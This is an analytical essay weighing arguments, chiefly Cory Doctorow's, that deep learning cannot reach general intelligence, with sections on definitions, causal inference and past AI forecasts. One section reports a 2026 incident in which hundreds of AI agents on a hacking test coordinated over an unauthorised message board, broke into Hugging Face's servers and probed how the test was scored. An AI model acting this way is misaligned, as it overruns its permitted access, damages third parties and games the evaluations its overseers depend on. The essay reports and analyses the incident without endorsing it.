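# Arguments that deep learning cannot lead to general intelligence, and that biological structure is required

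## What the sceptics claim, and how strong each claim is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine that could learn and perform about the full range of cognitive tasks that people can. Most of the companies trying to build one rely on deep learning, which trains many-layered artificial neural networks by adjusting their numerical weights to reduce a measured error. Some critics hold that no amount of improvement to present machine learning will produce general intelligence. The writer Cory Doctorow put this view into popular form when he compared the effort to breeding horses in the hope of getting an engine. Others add that general intelligence requires something biological that these systems lack: a body, the wiring of a real brain, or life itself.

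The sceptics' claims differ greatly in strength. The claim that larger chatbots will not become generally intelligent is a forecast about one engineering strategy. The claim that no computer program could be generally intelligent is much stronger, because it covers every machine that anyone might program, and evidence for the forecast does little to support it. To keep the two apart, readers need some idea of how today's systems work and what people mean by general intelligence.

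### How developers build a present system

The argument is mostly about large language models (LLMs). Their training begins with a great mass of text, which developers cut into tokens, meaning words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. If $x_t$ is the token that actually stands at position $t$, the error over a passage is

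$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights together. The error is small when the network gave a high probability to what the author in fact wrote. The training procedure works out, for each weight, which direction of change would lower the error, moves the weight slightly that way, and goes on to the next batch of text. According to *RLP* (2025), a paper that proposes a change to this stage, next-token prediction remains the standard objective for pre-training.

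A network fresh from pre-training continues text and does little else. Give it a question and it may produce four more questions, since lists of questions are common in its data. Developers therefore train it further on examples of instructions with good responses, and then usually apply reinforcement learning, in which the model tries outputs and the procedure adjusts it towards those that earn reward. *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (2025) gives the quantity to maximise as

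$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim D,\; o \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid q)}\,[\,r(o)\,]$$

Training draws a question $q$ from a collection $D$, lets the model with weights $\theta$ produce an output $o$, scores it with $r(o)$, and changes the weights so that the average score rises. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they prefer. Its prediction serves as the score. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a fixed rule sets the score by checking the output against a known answer, which suits mathematics and programming. *Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Models* (Liu, 2025), a survey of these methods, treats this kind of training as central to recent gains in reasoning.

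Users then interact with the model through a larger piece of software. Before answering, the model can write out its working at length, and may try one approach, drop it and start another. It can also search the web, run code or operate a computer. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, recommends testing the whole system, because the core model alone no longer shows what a deployed system can do. The paper acknowledges the drawback that the intelligence credited to a model then depends on the software around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

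Sceptics often call all of this training autocomplete. The word is fair for pre-training, where the target is whatever text came next, but it fits the later training badly. When the reward goes to a correct answer, the network has no text to match. Any sequence of tokens that reaches the right answer earns the reward, including sequences that no person ever wrote. The finished model still produces one token at a time, but a mathematician at a keyboard also types one character at a time, so we can infer very little from the form of the output about the process behind it. Researchers have also combined the two stages. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) describes a method in which the model reasons about a passage before guessing the next token, and earns a reward if the guess is right.

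None of this shows that the resulting system understands anything. A critic can reply that reward merely selects among patterns the model had already learned in pre-training. That argument deserves an answer, but it concerns the whole system, and a critic who only calls the system autocomplete has not made it.

### What would count as general intelligence

A system might be able to prove new theorems but not load a dishwasher. Whether it is generally intelligent depends almost entirely on whose definition is used.

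Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, count an AI as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as wide-ranging and as good as those of a well-educated adult. They start from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists based on about a century of test results, and divide general intelligence into ten components worth 10% each, among them reading and writing, working memory and visual processing. They deliberately leave out motor skills and touch, because they want to measure the mind and not its actuators and sensors. Being unable to load a dishwasher would therefore lose a system no marks. Proving new theorems would also add almost nothing to the score of GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, which already had full marks for mathematics and scored 57% overall, against 27% for GPT-4 (2023). Both models got zero for long-term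 memory storage, the ability to go on learning and to keep what one has learned. A theorem-prover that forgot every conversation would fall short of this definition because of its memory, whether or not it could load a dishwasher.

Burnell and colleagues also list ten faculties, but they include "motor control" in one of them, generation, alongside writing, speaking and operating a computer. They would compare a system with a representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, and they say that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty cannot match the generality of human intelligence. Whether the theorem-prover lags in generation depends on how heavily the scorer weighs poor motor control against fluent writing, and Burnell and colleagues leave the scoring method open.

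OpenAI's charter uses a different standard: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Whether the system meets it depends on how much paid work needs hands, and on what counts as "most". François Chollet, who devised the ARC puzzles that many laboratories use as a test, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given what it starts with and how much experience it gets. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) restates his point that benchmarks measure skill, which enough training data can produce without any general capacity to reason. To apply Chollet's definition, one would have to know how much practice the system needed for the theorems and how much it would need for the dishes.

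According to Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky*, the term AGI at first covered physical jobs such as making coffee or fixing a car, but most of the field turned to narrower definitions as robotics lagged behind. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a compromise in which physical abilities add to a system's generality but are not required for it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the definition based on a well-educated adult does not settle whether a system qualifies if it performs only when prompted.

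Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including Yann LeCun, one of the best-known critics of LLMs, propose dropping the word "general" in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. They argue that people are specialists in what evolution made important to them. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, plays poorly compared with an ordinary chess program. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has answered that the brain is general in the sense that it could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that nobody has unlimited amounts of these. If they are right, the claim that machines will never be general doesn't distinguish machines from people. The sceptics' thesis is interesting only if it uses a standard of generality that people meet.

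People use many different standards for AGI, so a claim that it has arrived is hard to assess unless the speaker says which one they mean. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI said in September 2026 that AGI was here, but the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither specified a definition or a test. A sceptic's claim that AGI will never come is just as hard to assess if the sceptic doesn't define it.

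### Six claims and what would refute them

| Claim | What it asserts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling claim | Enlarging today's systems, with more parameters, data and computation but the same basic method, will not produce general intelligence | A generally intelligent system that differs from today's only in size |
| Method claim | No improvement that keeps the core of deep learning will produce it | A generally intelligent system of any design that still owes its abilities to layered networks trained by reducing an error |
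| Computability claim | No computer program of any kind can have it, or feasibly be given it | Any generally intelligent program that people can actually build, a simulated brain included |
| Embodiment claim | It requires a body that senses and acts in an environment | General intelligence in a system without such a body |
| Brain-structure claim | It requires features of real neurons or brain wiring that artificial networks lack | General intelligence in a system without the features in question |
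| Organism claim | It requires a living, self-maintaining system | General intelligence in a machine that is not alive |

The computability claim implies the method claim, because a deep network is a computer program. The method claim implies the scaling claim, because enlarging a network is one way to improve it while keeping its core. Evidence that refutes a weaker claim therefore also refutes the stronger ones. If size alone produced general intelligence, all three claims would be false. If a network with some new kind of memory, still trained by reducing an error, achieved general intelligence, that would refute the method and computability claims but not the scaling claim. A generally intelligent program that did not use deep learning would refute only the computability claim.

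Someone can therefore be quite sure of the scaling claim and think the method claim false. Goldfeder and colleagues are close to that position. They recommend self-supervised learning, in which a network learns by predicting parts of its raw data from other parts, together with world models, which are internal representations of how part of the world is arranged and changes. Researchers usually build both out of deep networks. So however many researchers say in a survey that scaling will not suffice, their answers are not evidence for the method claim.

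Successes need to be interpreted with the same care. If a critic predicts that larger models will keep failing at some task and they then pass it, the critic has lost one argument for the scaling claim. The method claim still stands if it rests on other grounds, such as a supposed inability to keep learning after training. Only reaching general intelligence through scale would refute both claims. The meaning of "today's systems" also changes over time. A model with a great deal of reinforcement learning added neither refutes nor supports a critic who said in 2022 that bigger next-token predictors would never be enough, because it is more than a bigger predictor and so cannot show what size alone would have done.

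The biological claims connect to these three more loosely. The embodiment claim implies the scaling claim for systems that have no body, because more text and more processors do not add one. It does not imply the method claim, because a deep network controlling a robot would meet the condition. How much it rules out also depends on what counts as a body. An AI agent that reads a screen and moves a cursor senses and acts in an environment of a sort, and if that is enough, current agents already qualify.

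The brain-structure claim implies the method claim only if nobody can build the missing feature into a network and still train it in the usual way. It does not imply the embodiment claim, since a brain kept alive in a vat would have the right structure but no body. It also leaves the computability claim open, because a program might simulate the neurons in whatever detail matters.

The organism claim is more demanding. It implies the embodiment claim, because an organism has a body and responds to its surroundings, but not the brain-structure claim, because a defender could allow for a living intelligence with wiring quite unlike ours. Whether it also rules out every deep-learning system, or every program, depends on whether a machine that runs one could count as alive. People who think life requires real chemistry will say it could not, but those who would accept a robot that repairs and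 fuels itself may disagree.

All three biological claims are hard to assess because humans are the only uncontested example of general intelligence. Humans have a body, neurons, a metabolism and a long childhood, so we cannot tell from this example alone which of these are responsible for their intelligence. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, therefore first tests any proposed requirement by asking whether every general intelligence would need it or people merely happen to have it. Bakshi argues that neither continued scaling nor any single advance in architecture can produce AGI. This thesis is slightly stronger than the scaling claim, but weaker than the method claim because it allows that several advances together might succeed.

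### Missing now, or impossible

Much sceptical writing lists things that present systems cannot do. Such a list may be accurate without showing what is possible. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that Hassabis counts continual learning, memory and reliable reasoning among the unsolved problems but still expects AGI in 2028 or 2029. His forecast may well be wrong, but it is consistent with those problems being unsolved now. Hendrycks and colleagues gave a similar list in October 2025 and concluded that a score of 100% was unlikely within the next year.

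To get from "it lacks this" to "it can never have general intelligence", a critic needs two further premises: that general intelligence requires the missing thing, and that no change that keeps the method can supply it. Critics tend to omit the second. For example, Will Conner, a reader commenting on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy blog Daily Nous, suggests that anything generally intelligent must be able to form new goals in novel situations and pursue them adaptively. If so, he writes, LLMs are not generally intelligent at present and are also "in principle incapable" of becoming so. If the requirement holds and LLMs lack the ability today, it follows that they are not generally intelligent today. But the claim that they are incapable in principle also requires showing that no LLM could acquire the ability.

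### Intelligence and consciousness

Intelligence, in every definition above, concerns what a system can do or learn to do, while consciousness concerns whether it experiences anything. One may exist without the other. A newborn baby presumably feels hunger but can do very little about it, and a highly capable machine might feel nothing. Goldfeder and colleagues mention the view that a machine without experience would only simulate intelligence, however well it performed. They set it aside because it offers engineers no falsifiable test.

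Some arguments draw a conclusion about performance from a premise about experience, such as "There is nobody in there, so it will never make a real discovery." This assumes that experience contributes something to discovery that no unfeeling process could. That may be true, but it needs its own argument. People make the reverse mistake when they infer from a system's fluent conversation that it must have experiences.

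Other critics who say that a machine does not really think mean that it gets its answers in the wrong way. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting at Daily Nous, uses the old example of a look-up table large enough to hold a suitable reply to every possible typed conversation. Its output would be faultless, but nobody would call it intelligent. The example weakens definitions that consider only what a system accomplishes and not how, a choice Burnell and colleagues make deliberately. It is less relevant to LLMs. Maudlin concedes that the table might have to be larger than the visible universe, but adds that LLMs prove an unintelligent system can produce generally good output at a manageable size. This assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute. A system small enough to build cannot store a reply for everything, so when it copes with a problem that nobody has posed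 before, it must be doing something other than looking the answer up.

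## Cory Doctorow's argument that statistics cannot become understanding

Cory Doctorow has argued in plain language since 2020 that no improvement to machine learning could give it the understanding it lacks. He is a science-fiction novelist and digital-rights campaigner, not a machine-learning researcher, but the main steps of his argument also appear in more technical writing.

### How the argument developed

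In *Full Employment* (2020), a July column for the science-fiction magazine Locus, Doctorow writes that he sees no path from steady improvements in machine learning to a general AI, just as he sees none from better horse-breeding to an internal combustion engine. The column is mainly about jobs and climate change, and it gives no further reason for this view.

He gave his reasons in the November issue, in *Past Performance is Not Indicative of Future Results*. Machine learning, he says, is a tool for statistical inference, which means it searches training data for things that go together. If you usually type "darling" after "hey", your phone learns to suggest it. He calls the method "theory-free". A program that detects faces has learned that certain shapes go with the label "face", but not what eyes or mouths are, so doorbell cameras sometimes warn their owners about faces in melting snow.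 Because the program has no explanation of why things go together, Doctorow argues, it cannot detect its own mistakes.

The same column repeats the argument with a blacksmith in place of the horse. "Machine-learning is metal-beating," Doctorow writes. People understood pistons and expanding gases long before anyone built an internal combustion engine, but a smith with a hammer cannot shape metal accurately enough for one. The best smith might get a working piston by throwing away many bad ones, and the engine would still run badly. Reliable engines needed casting and machining, which no refinement of hammering would have produced.

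In April 2026 Doctorow appeared on a panel in Montreal with Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for his work on deep learning and expects AI to become superhuman soon. Afterwards, in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers*, Doctorow repeated his claim that current statistical techniques will not lead to intelligence, and linked to the July 2020 column. The post adds an objection to Bengio's call for precautions. Pascal's wager is the argument that people should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite and they lose little if they are wrong. Doctorow asks those who make a similar bet on AI how they would know that they had lost. By his figures the world has already spent $1.4 trillion, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, says it will take another $2–3 trillion. If that fails too, he argues, believers can always ask for more money.

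That is a reasonable question for anyone who says that success only takes more money, but it does not show that they are wrong. Doctorow also does not say in the post what a machine would have to do for *him* to lose. Researchers who expect scaling to work do make some predictions that could fail, such as how far a network's error will fall for a given increase in computation. The comparison with Pascal also fits Bengio badly. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, a general reply to this kind of comparison, begins its criticism of the original wager by pointing out that many religions promise eternal bliss. A more direct difference is that Pascal's reasoning is supposed to work however unlikely God's existence is, while Bengio thinks superhuman AI is likely.

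Doctorow's book *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Life After AI* followed in June 2026. Washington Monthly's *Cory Doctorow Is Making Peace with AI* (2026) quotes its central passage. In it, Doctorow denies that a conscious being is a "word-guessing app" with more words and more computing power, and says that adding processors and training data will not make a superintelligence. He adds that no horse is going to "foal a locomotive". The reviewer finds the passage conclusive, and Quillette's *The Modern Mythology of AI* (2026) agrees that LLMs are useful but are not thinking. But the passage only states Doctorow's conclusion, and his reasons are still the ones he gave in November 2020.

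These versions also differ in strength. In the book's sentence about processors and training data, Doctorow makes only the scaling claim. In the column's remark about continuous improvements to machine learning, he makes the method claim, which is much harder to establish and does not follow from the scaling claim.

### The premises

Set out in order, the November 2020 argument runs roughly like this:

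1. Machine learning finds correlations in data.
2. A system that only finds correlations has no theory of what causes them.
3. Intelligence includes comprehension, and comprehension requires such a theory.
4. No series of improvements in finding correlations will produce comprehension.
5. So no series of improvements in machine learning will produce intelligence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Doctorow supports the first premise with a description, the second with examples and the third with a single sentence. For the fourth, he relies on the analogy.

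The description fit the programs of 2020 that sorted images and completed phrases. It fits current systems less well, because reinforcement learning rewards a model for reaching a correct answer, and a model that runs code and reads the result can learn the effects of its own actions. Doctorow could reply that this is still statistics, since training only adjusts weights to fit regularities in experience. But if "statistical inference" is that broad, it may cover most of how a child learns about the world, and then it is much less obvious that it can't lead to comprehension.

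Doctorow's policing example makes his best case that correlation is not enough. Police who stop and search Black people more often will find more crime in Black neighbourhoods, and a program trained on the arrest records will reproduce this pattern as if it showed where crime happens. A human statistician who had only those records could not detect the error either without knowing how the police had gathered them. The example therefore shows that a system cannot recover what its data leave out, but not that a system with wider data would make the same mistake.

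Something similar is true of Doctorow's example of a wink, which he takes from an essay by the anthropologist Clifford Geertz. As Doctorow tells it, Geertz saw one person wink at another and had to speak to them both to learn whether the wink was a flirtation, a threat or a reaction to dust. (Geertz in fact took the example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who had imagined it.) So even an observer who certainly has comprehension cannot interpret the wink without more information. Doctorow calls the missing part "uncomputable". Taken literally, that word would commit him to the computability claim, for which he offers no argument.

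Doctorow's remaining example is a group of physicists who, he says, predicted that Albion College in Michigan would have at most 100 coronavirus cases. In his account, the number passed 700 within days because their model didn't allow for students getting drunk at parties. He gives no source, and a reader reported in the comments that they had searched for the story and couldn't find it. Even if it is accurate, it is a poor example of theory-free learning. He doesn't say that the physicists used machine learning, and people who build epidemic models by hand usually start from a theory of how the disease spreads, so the model probably failed because its theory was incomplete.

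Doctorow supports the claim about intelligence by saying that all the leading definitions include comprehension, although he also says there is no consensus on what intelligence means. Neither OpenAI's standard of economically valuable work nor Chollet's standard of efficient learning mentions comprehension. Researchers can test for comprehension if it means something that shows in performance, such as noticing one's own mistakes. But if it need not show in performance, a system could meet either standard without it.

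Doctorow wrote in 2020 that calculating probabilities would not tell you whether students will get drunk and breathe on each other. A current chatbot can easily mention parties when asked about the risks of reopening a campus in an epidemic. Doctorow would presumably say that it is repeating what people have written. He may be right, but he would then be objecting to how the system gets its answer, rather than predicting that it won't give one.

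### What the analogy can and cannot do

Doctorow's remaining claim, that no series of improvements will get from correlation to comprehension, rests on the analogies of the horse and the hammer. We know that breeding horses will not produce an engine because we know what horses and engines are made of and how each works. Nobody has comparable knowledge of intelligence. Comparing machine learning to the horse and intelligence to the engine therefore assumes that improving machine learning cannot produce intelligence, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

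Horse-breeding is also an awkward analogy for Doctorow to choose, because natural selection, the closest thing to it in nature, produced human intelligence by small changes from ancestors that had nothing like it. In the blog post *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* (2021), Scott Alexander makes the related point that human brains are remarkably similar to rat brains, only much bigger. This doesn't show that training a network will have the same result. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years and worked on living bodies, which some critics think was decisive. But the example does refute the general principle that a process without understanding cannot produce something that understands through gradual improvement.

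The blacksmith analogy is a better argument, because hammering does produce a rough piston, and it stops there for a known reason, which is that a hammer is not accurate enough. To apply the analogy to machine learning, Doctorow would have to identify a corresponding limit, some level of error or misunderstanding that better training cannot get below. He suggests that the limit is a lack of causal knowledge. But whether networks trained on correlations lack causal knowledge is an empirical question, and researchers have run experiments on it.

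In a comment under the November column, a reader raises another difficulty. The reader concedes that general intelligence has no limited domain, and concludes that we will "need to build the machines that will build the machines" that achieve it, with machine learning as the first step. Toolmakers did have to build the first machine tools with older tools. On this view, the smith's work was a step towards the engine, even though no engine would contain a hammered piston. The reader allows that the eventual system might work quite differently, and so gives up the method claim, but still holds that present work is progress.

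Other direct replies are less useful. Tom Cheesewright, a futurist who answered the July column in *A race between the four horsemen*, is more willing than Doctorow to believe that current systems could evolve into something more general, though he agrees that the gap is large. Miessler (2025), in *Thoughts on Doctorow's 'Reverse Centaurs' AI Talk*, objects that people who call AI "auto-complete" misunderstand what it is. He compares Doctorow with Paul Krugman, who said in the 1990s that nobody would use the internet. This analogy has the same weakness as the horse analogy, because although Krugman was wrong about the internet, other sceptics have been right about other inventions.

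### When is early success evidence of a path?

Doctorow's argument resembles one from the 1960s, when the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel accused optimists about AI of what he called the first-step fallacy. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a longtime critic of AI, explains it in *A History of First Step Fallacies* (Dreyfus, 2012). People who commit the fallacy take a limited early success as a reason to expect final success, because they describe the first step in a way that already assumes the last one will succeed. Dreyfus compares them with someone who climbs a hill and expects to reach the sky by carrying on. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell took up the point in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), where the first of her four fallacies is the belief that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence. If it does not, real progress on narrow tasks may bring us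 no nearer to general intelligence.

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, announced in 1957 that machines could already think, learn and create, and predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat a reigning champion in a match until 1997. Dreyfus gave numerous examples of small successes that had led to overconfidence, according to a review of one of his books in The New York Review of Books.

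The fallacy is to overestimate what an early success proves. Pointing it out removes a reason to think that the path leads to general intelligence, but gives no reason to think that it doesn't. Bar-Hillel's warning therefore supports only the claim that early successes don't show that the path leads there, which is weaker than Doctorow's conclusion that it does not.

Early success is sometimes good evidence, and it's possible to say when. Let $H$ be the hypothesis that a method will lead all the way to some goal, and $E$ an early success. Bayes' theorem gives

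$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\neg H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \neg H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\neg H)}$$

The success raises the odds of $H$ only to the extent that it was more likely if the method can reach general intelligence than if it can't. If we should have expected the success either way, it is almost no evidence about $H$.

Daniel Bobrow's STUDENT, a program from 1964, solved algebra problems written in a restricted form of English by looking for certain phrases and turning them into equations. A commenter under Doctorow's July column mentions it as a neat idea that turned out not to extend to understanding language in general. The program would have solved its chosen problems equally well whether or not its technique could ever cope with ordinary English, so its success was no evidence that the technique could.

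AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself, counts against Doctorow's argument. According to Alexander, DeepMind took a system that had mastered Go and set it to learn chess, at which it reached world-champion strength within a day, and then did the same with shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. If its success at Go had depended on something peculiar to Go, it should have failed at chess, so that success was a first step towards a general learner of board games. Alexander acknowledges that it was not evidence of a path to everything else. AlphaZero could not learn to invent rockets, because that is not a game it can play against itself millions of times.

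The deciding factor was whether the same method kept working when the task changed. Better scores on a familiar kind of test are therefore weak evidence about general intelligence in LLMs, while success on tasks unlike those in training is stronger evidence. A sceptic has to count such success against the sceptical view, even if it is far from conclusive.

Some sceptics have also treated a present difficulty as a permanent one. In *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, Papert (1968) makes fun of Dreyfus for arguing that a computer-controlled mechanical arm could not be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played it against people. This has no bearing on Dreyfus's deeper objections to AI, but it is a reason to be careful with confident claims about what machines will never do.

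### From intelligence to consciousness

Most of Doctorow's November column is about understanding, but in the last paragraph he shifts to consciousness, saying it is wishful thinking to expect it to come from better statistical inference. The book has a similar shift, from what a conscious being is to what will not produce a superintelligence. The argument does not connect consciousness to either understanding or superintelligence.

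Alexander was answering a reader who had said there is no "becoming self aware" in algorithms, but his reply applies equally to Doctorow. Computers that nobody thinks are self-aware already beat people at chess, Go and the video game StarCraft, and he expects them to do whatever else people think requires self-awareness. He then develops a remark by the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. You could study a submarine's plans and correctly prove that nothing in its engine or reactor swims, but the submarine could still launch a nuclear missile at you.

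Doctorow accepts the general point when he writes about companies. In the Pascal's wager post, he calls limited liability corporations "artificial lifeforms" that have escaped our control and threaten our species' survival. He doesn't suggest that corporations feel anything, and his warning doesn't require them to.

But the submarine comparison doesn't refute the whole argument, because we do not yet know whether a system without comprehension can do everything a person can. Swimming is only one way to cross an ocean, but comprehension might be the only way to solve some problems, such as those that require noticing that one's approach has gone wrong. This is the strongest reading of Doctorow's argument, and it doesn't depend on consciousness.

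### Two readings of the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were supposed to be working separately on a test of hacking skill, and many reports described them as having gone rogue. In *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (Doctorow, 2026), published that September, Doctorow denies that they did.

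Doctorow takes his explanation largely from a podcast conversation between the writers Ed Zitron and Cal Newport. In it, a simple program describes the task to the chatbot, asks what to do, carries out the suggestion, and returns with the result and a request for the next step. The chatbot draws its suggestions from published records of earlier hacking contests. Some contestants in those records had broken the rules, for example by passing messages through other people's websites, so the agents did the same. Doctorow remembers hearing in the 2000s about teenage girls who used a similar trick to get round a school firewall, chatting in the comments under an old blog post. The agents' messages sounded like a film script, he says, because young hackers like to boast and the chatbot had learned from their transcripts. On this account, the agents were replaying their training text rather than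 setting goals of their own.

METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, had published its own account, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, in August. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had no permission to use, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Doctorow describes the break-in as a way of cheating on the test, but according to METR, the agents' actions seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the test's scoring worked and less at stealing the answers.

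The two accounts agree on more than their tone suggests. METR's findings are compatible with a simple program prompting the model at every step, and with the agents having learned both their tactics and their style from human hackers. People also learn tactics from others, and we do not usually conclude that they have no aims. The accounts disagree about whether old transcripts can explain the whole episode. The transcripts explain the boasting well, and why an agent might think of leaving messages on a website. They explain much less well how hundreds of agents came to work together on the scoring of one particular test, which required keeping track of new facts and adjusting to them. Doctorow describes the chatbot as a front end to a database of past contests, but a database can only return what somebody has put in, so his description leaves little room for that kind of adjustment.

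On the other hand, METR's account of what the agents wanted is an interpretation based at least partly on text that the agents wrote. Anyone who thinks such text merely imitates people who had motives will not accept it as proof of a motive. A better test would be to change the situation and see whether the agents' behaviour changes as it would if they had the supposed aim. The incident is evidence about what the systems can do, but not about whether they are conscious.

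Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi give a more careful version of Doctorow's reading in *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, an essay that also mentions the Hugging Face agents. They draw on the work of Milman Parry and Albert Lord, who recorded illiterate singers of epic poetry in Yugoslavia in the 1930s. The singers composed each performance from stock characters, phrases and situations instead of memorising thousands of lines, so no two performances were the same. Farrell and Shalizi think an LLM does something similar with a vast store of written culture, including mathematics and programming, and that an agent acts out the resulting story in the world. They reject descriptions of AI as either a coming god or a parrot.

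This explains the boastful messages as well as Doctorow's account does, and it also allows for behaviour that no transcript contains. But it gives less support to the method claim. Farrell and Shalizi accept that agents have solved major open problems in mathematics. If recombining what people have written can achieve that much, its limits are not obvious, and Doctorow would have to show what they are.

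### The bubble and the boss

Most of what Doctorow writes about AI is about money and work. He has thought the industry is a financial bubble since at least 2023. *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* (Doctorow, 2023) compares it with Uber, another business that used investors' money to keep its users happy. In Salon's *AI doomerism is misplaced* (2026), an interview about the book, he says successful companies take part because investors value a growing company far more highly than one that has stopped growing, so a company that already dominates its market needs a new story about growth. He says the bubble doubled in a year, from $700 billion to $1.4 trillion.

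Doctorow objects most to the claim that AI will replace workers. Washington Monthly repeats his account of how a bank could arrive at an enormous value for the industry. The bank multiplies the 32,000 radiologists in the United States by an average salary of $360,000, then supposes that employers would pay 80% of the total for software that did the same job. That makes $9.2 billion, and the bank repeats the calculation for every other occupation. *Neuroscience, AI, and Society* (2025), the University of Washington's announcement of a talk he gave in December 2025, summarizes his worry that a salesman can convince your boss to replace you with AI even though it can't do your job.

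All of this could be true while the technical claim is false. Investors can pay far too much for a technology that works, as many did for internet companies in the late 1990s, and the internet kept improving after the crash. If the AI bubble burst, research would probably slow for lack of money, which would be a good reason to expect general intelligence later, but not to think that deep learning cannot produce it. Large profits would not show that it can, either, since a company can make a lot of money from a tool that never becomes generally intelligent.

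Doctorow is also suspicious of the people who warn about AI. In *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee* (Doctorow, 2023) he discusses a widely reported story about a US Air Force drone that killed its operator in a simulation. The simulation never took place, and he argues that such stories spread because making the product sound powerful is good for business. He later allows, in *On the sincerity of AI bosses* (Doctorow, 2026), that some executives sincerely believe the warnings while others use them to sell software. Either motive is a good reason not to take an executive's word for what a system can do, but not a reason to doubt a result that outsiders have checked. Doctorow's suspicion also hardly applies to Bengio, who wants an international consortium to develop AI as a public good.

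Doctorow's argument about jobs does not depend on his technical claim. In *Full Employment*, he says that even if somebody produced a general AI tomorrow, there would still be work for everyone who wanted it for the next 200 or 300 years, because coping with climate change will mean moving every coastal city in the world inland.

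## Whether learning from correlations yields a model of the world

Doctorow's argument depends on the premise that a system that learns correlations cannot learn what causes what. Part of that premise has been proved mathematically. The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out which causal questions statistics alone cannot answer, and later work showed how general this limit is. But the proof applies to a particular kind of learner, and it is not clear that current AI systems are of that kind.

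### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl distinguishes three levels of question. Questions about seeing ask what one observation tells us about another, such as what a symptom tells a doctor about a disease. Questions about doing ask what will happen if somebody acts: if I take an aspirin, will my headache go away? Questions about imagining ask what would have happened if somebody had acted differently, for example whether the headache would have gone away without the aspirin. In the notation of *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026), these are

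$$P(y \mid x), \qquad P(y \mid do(x)), \qquad P(y_x \mid x', y')$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ among the cases where $x$ happened to occur, while $P(y \mid do(x))$ is its probability if somebody brings $x$ about, regardless of the usual causes of $x$. Open umbrellas are good evidence of rain, but opening umbrellas doesn't make it rain. The last expression is the probability that $y$ would have occurred if $x$ had, given that $x'$ and $y'$ actually occurred.

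A model that can answer questions about imagining what would have happened can also answer questions about doing and seeing, but the reverse does not hold. Pearl points out in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) that even a controlled experiment cannot show how patients who took a drug would have fared without it, because nobody can go back and repeat the experiment on those patients without giving them the drug.

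In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) present the general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, which states that data from one level are almost never enough to answer all the questions at the next. Here, "almost never" means that the exceptions make up a zero share of all possible causal systems. According to *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021), the step from seeing to doing has no exceptions unless the learner starts with some assumptions about causes. The step from doing to imagining does have exceptions, such as systems in which nothing happens by chance.

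### Two explanations of the same crime figures

To put numbers on Doctorow's example of biased arrest records, suppose that two districts each have 100 crimes a month. Heavy patrols detect 60% of the crimes in district A and light patrols detect 20% in district B, so the police records show 60 crimes in A and 20 in B. An analyst who sees only the patrols and the records could arrive at this explanation. But the same data would also fit if residents reported the crimes, patrols made no difference, and 40% of crimes got into the records everywhere. A would then have 150 crimes a month and B would have 50.

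| Explanation | Crimes in A and B | Records now | Records if the patrols change places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrols produce the difference | 100 and 100 | 60 and 20 | 20 and 60 |
| Crime produces the difference | 150 and 50 | 60 and 20 | 60 and 20 |

Both explanations fit the records perfectly, and they would fit another ten years of records under the same patrols equally well. They differ only in their predictions of what would happen if the police chief moved the patrols. Neither more computing power nor a larger network would help the analyst choose between them.

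A survey of victims would help show whether A really has more crime. But even if it found 100 crimes in each district, the patrols might still be irrelevant, because people in A might be more willing to call the police. Moving the patrols is the quickest way to find out whether they matter.

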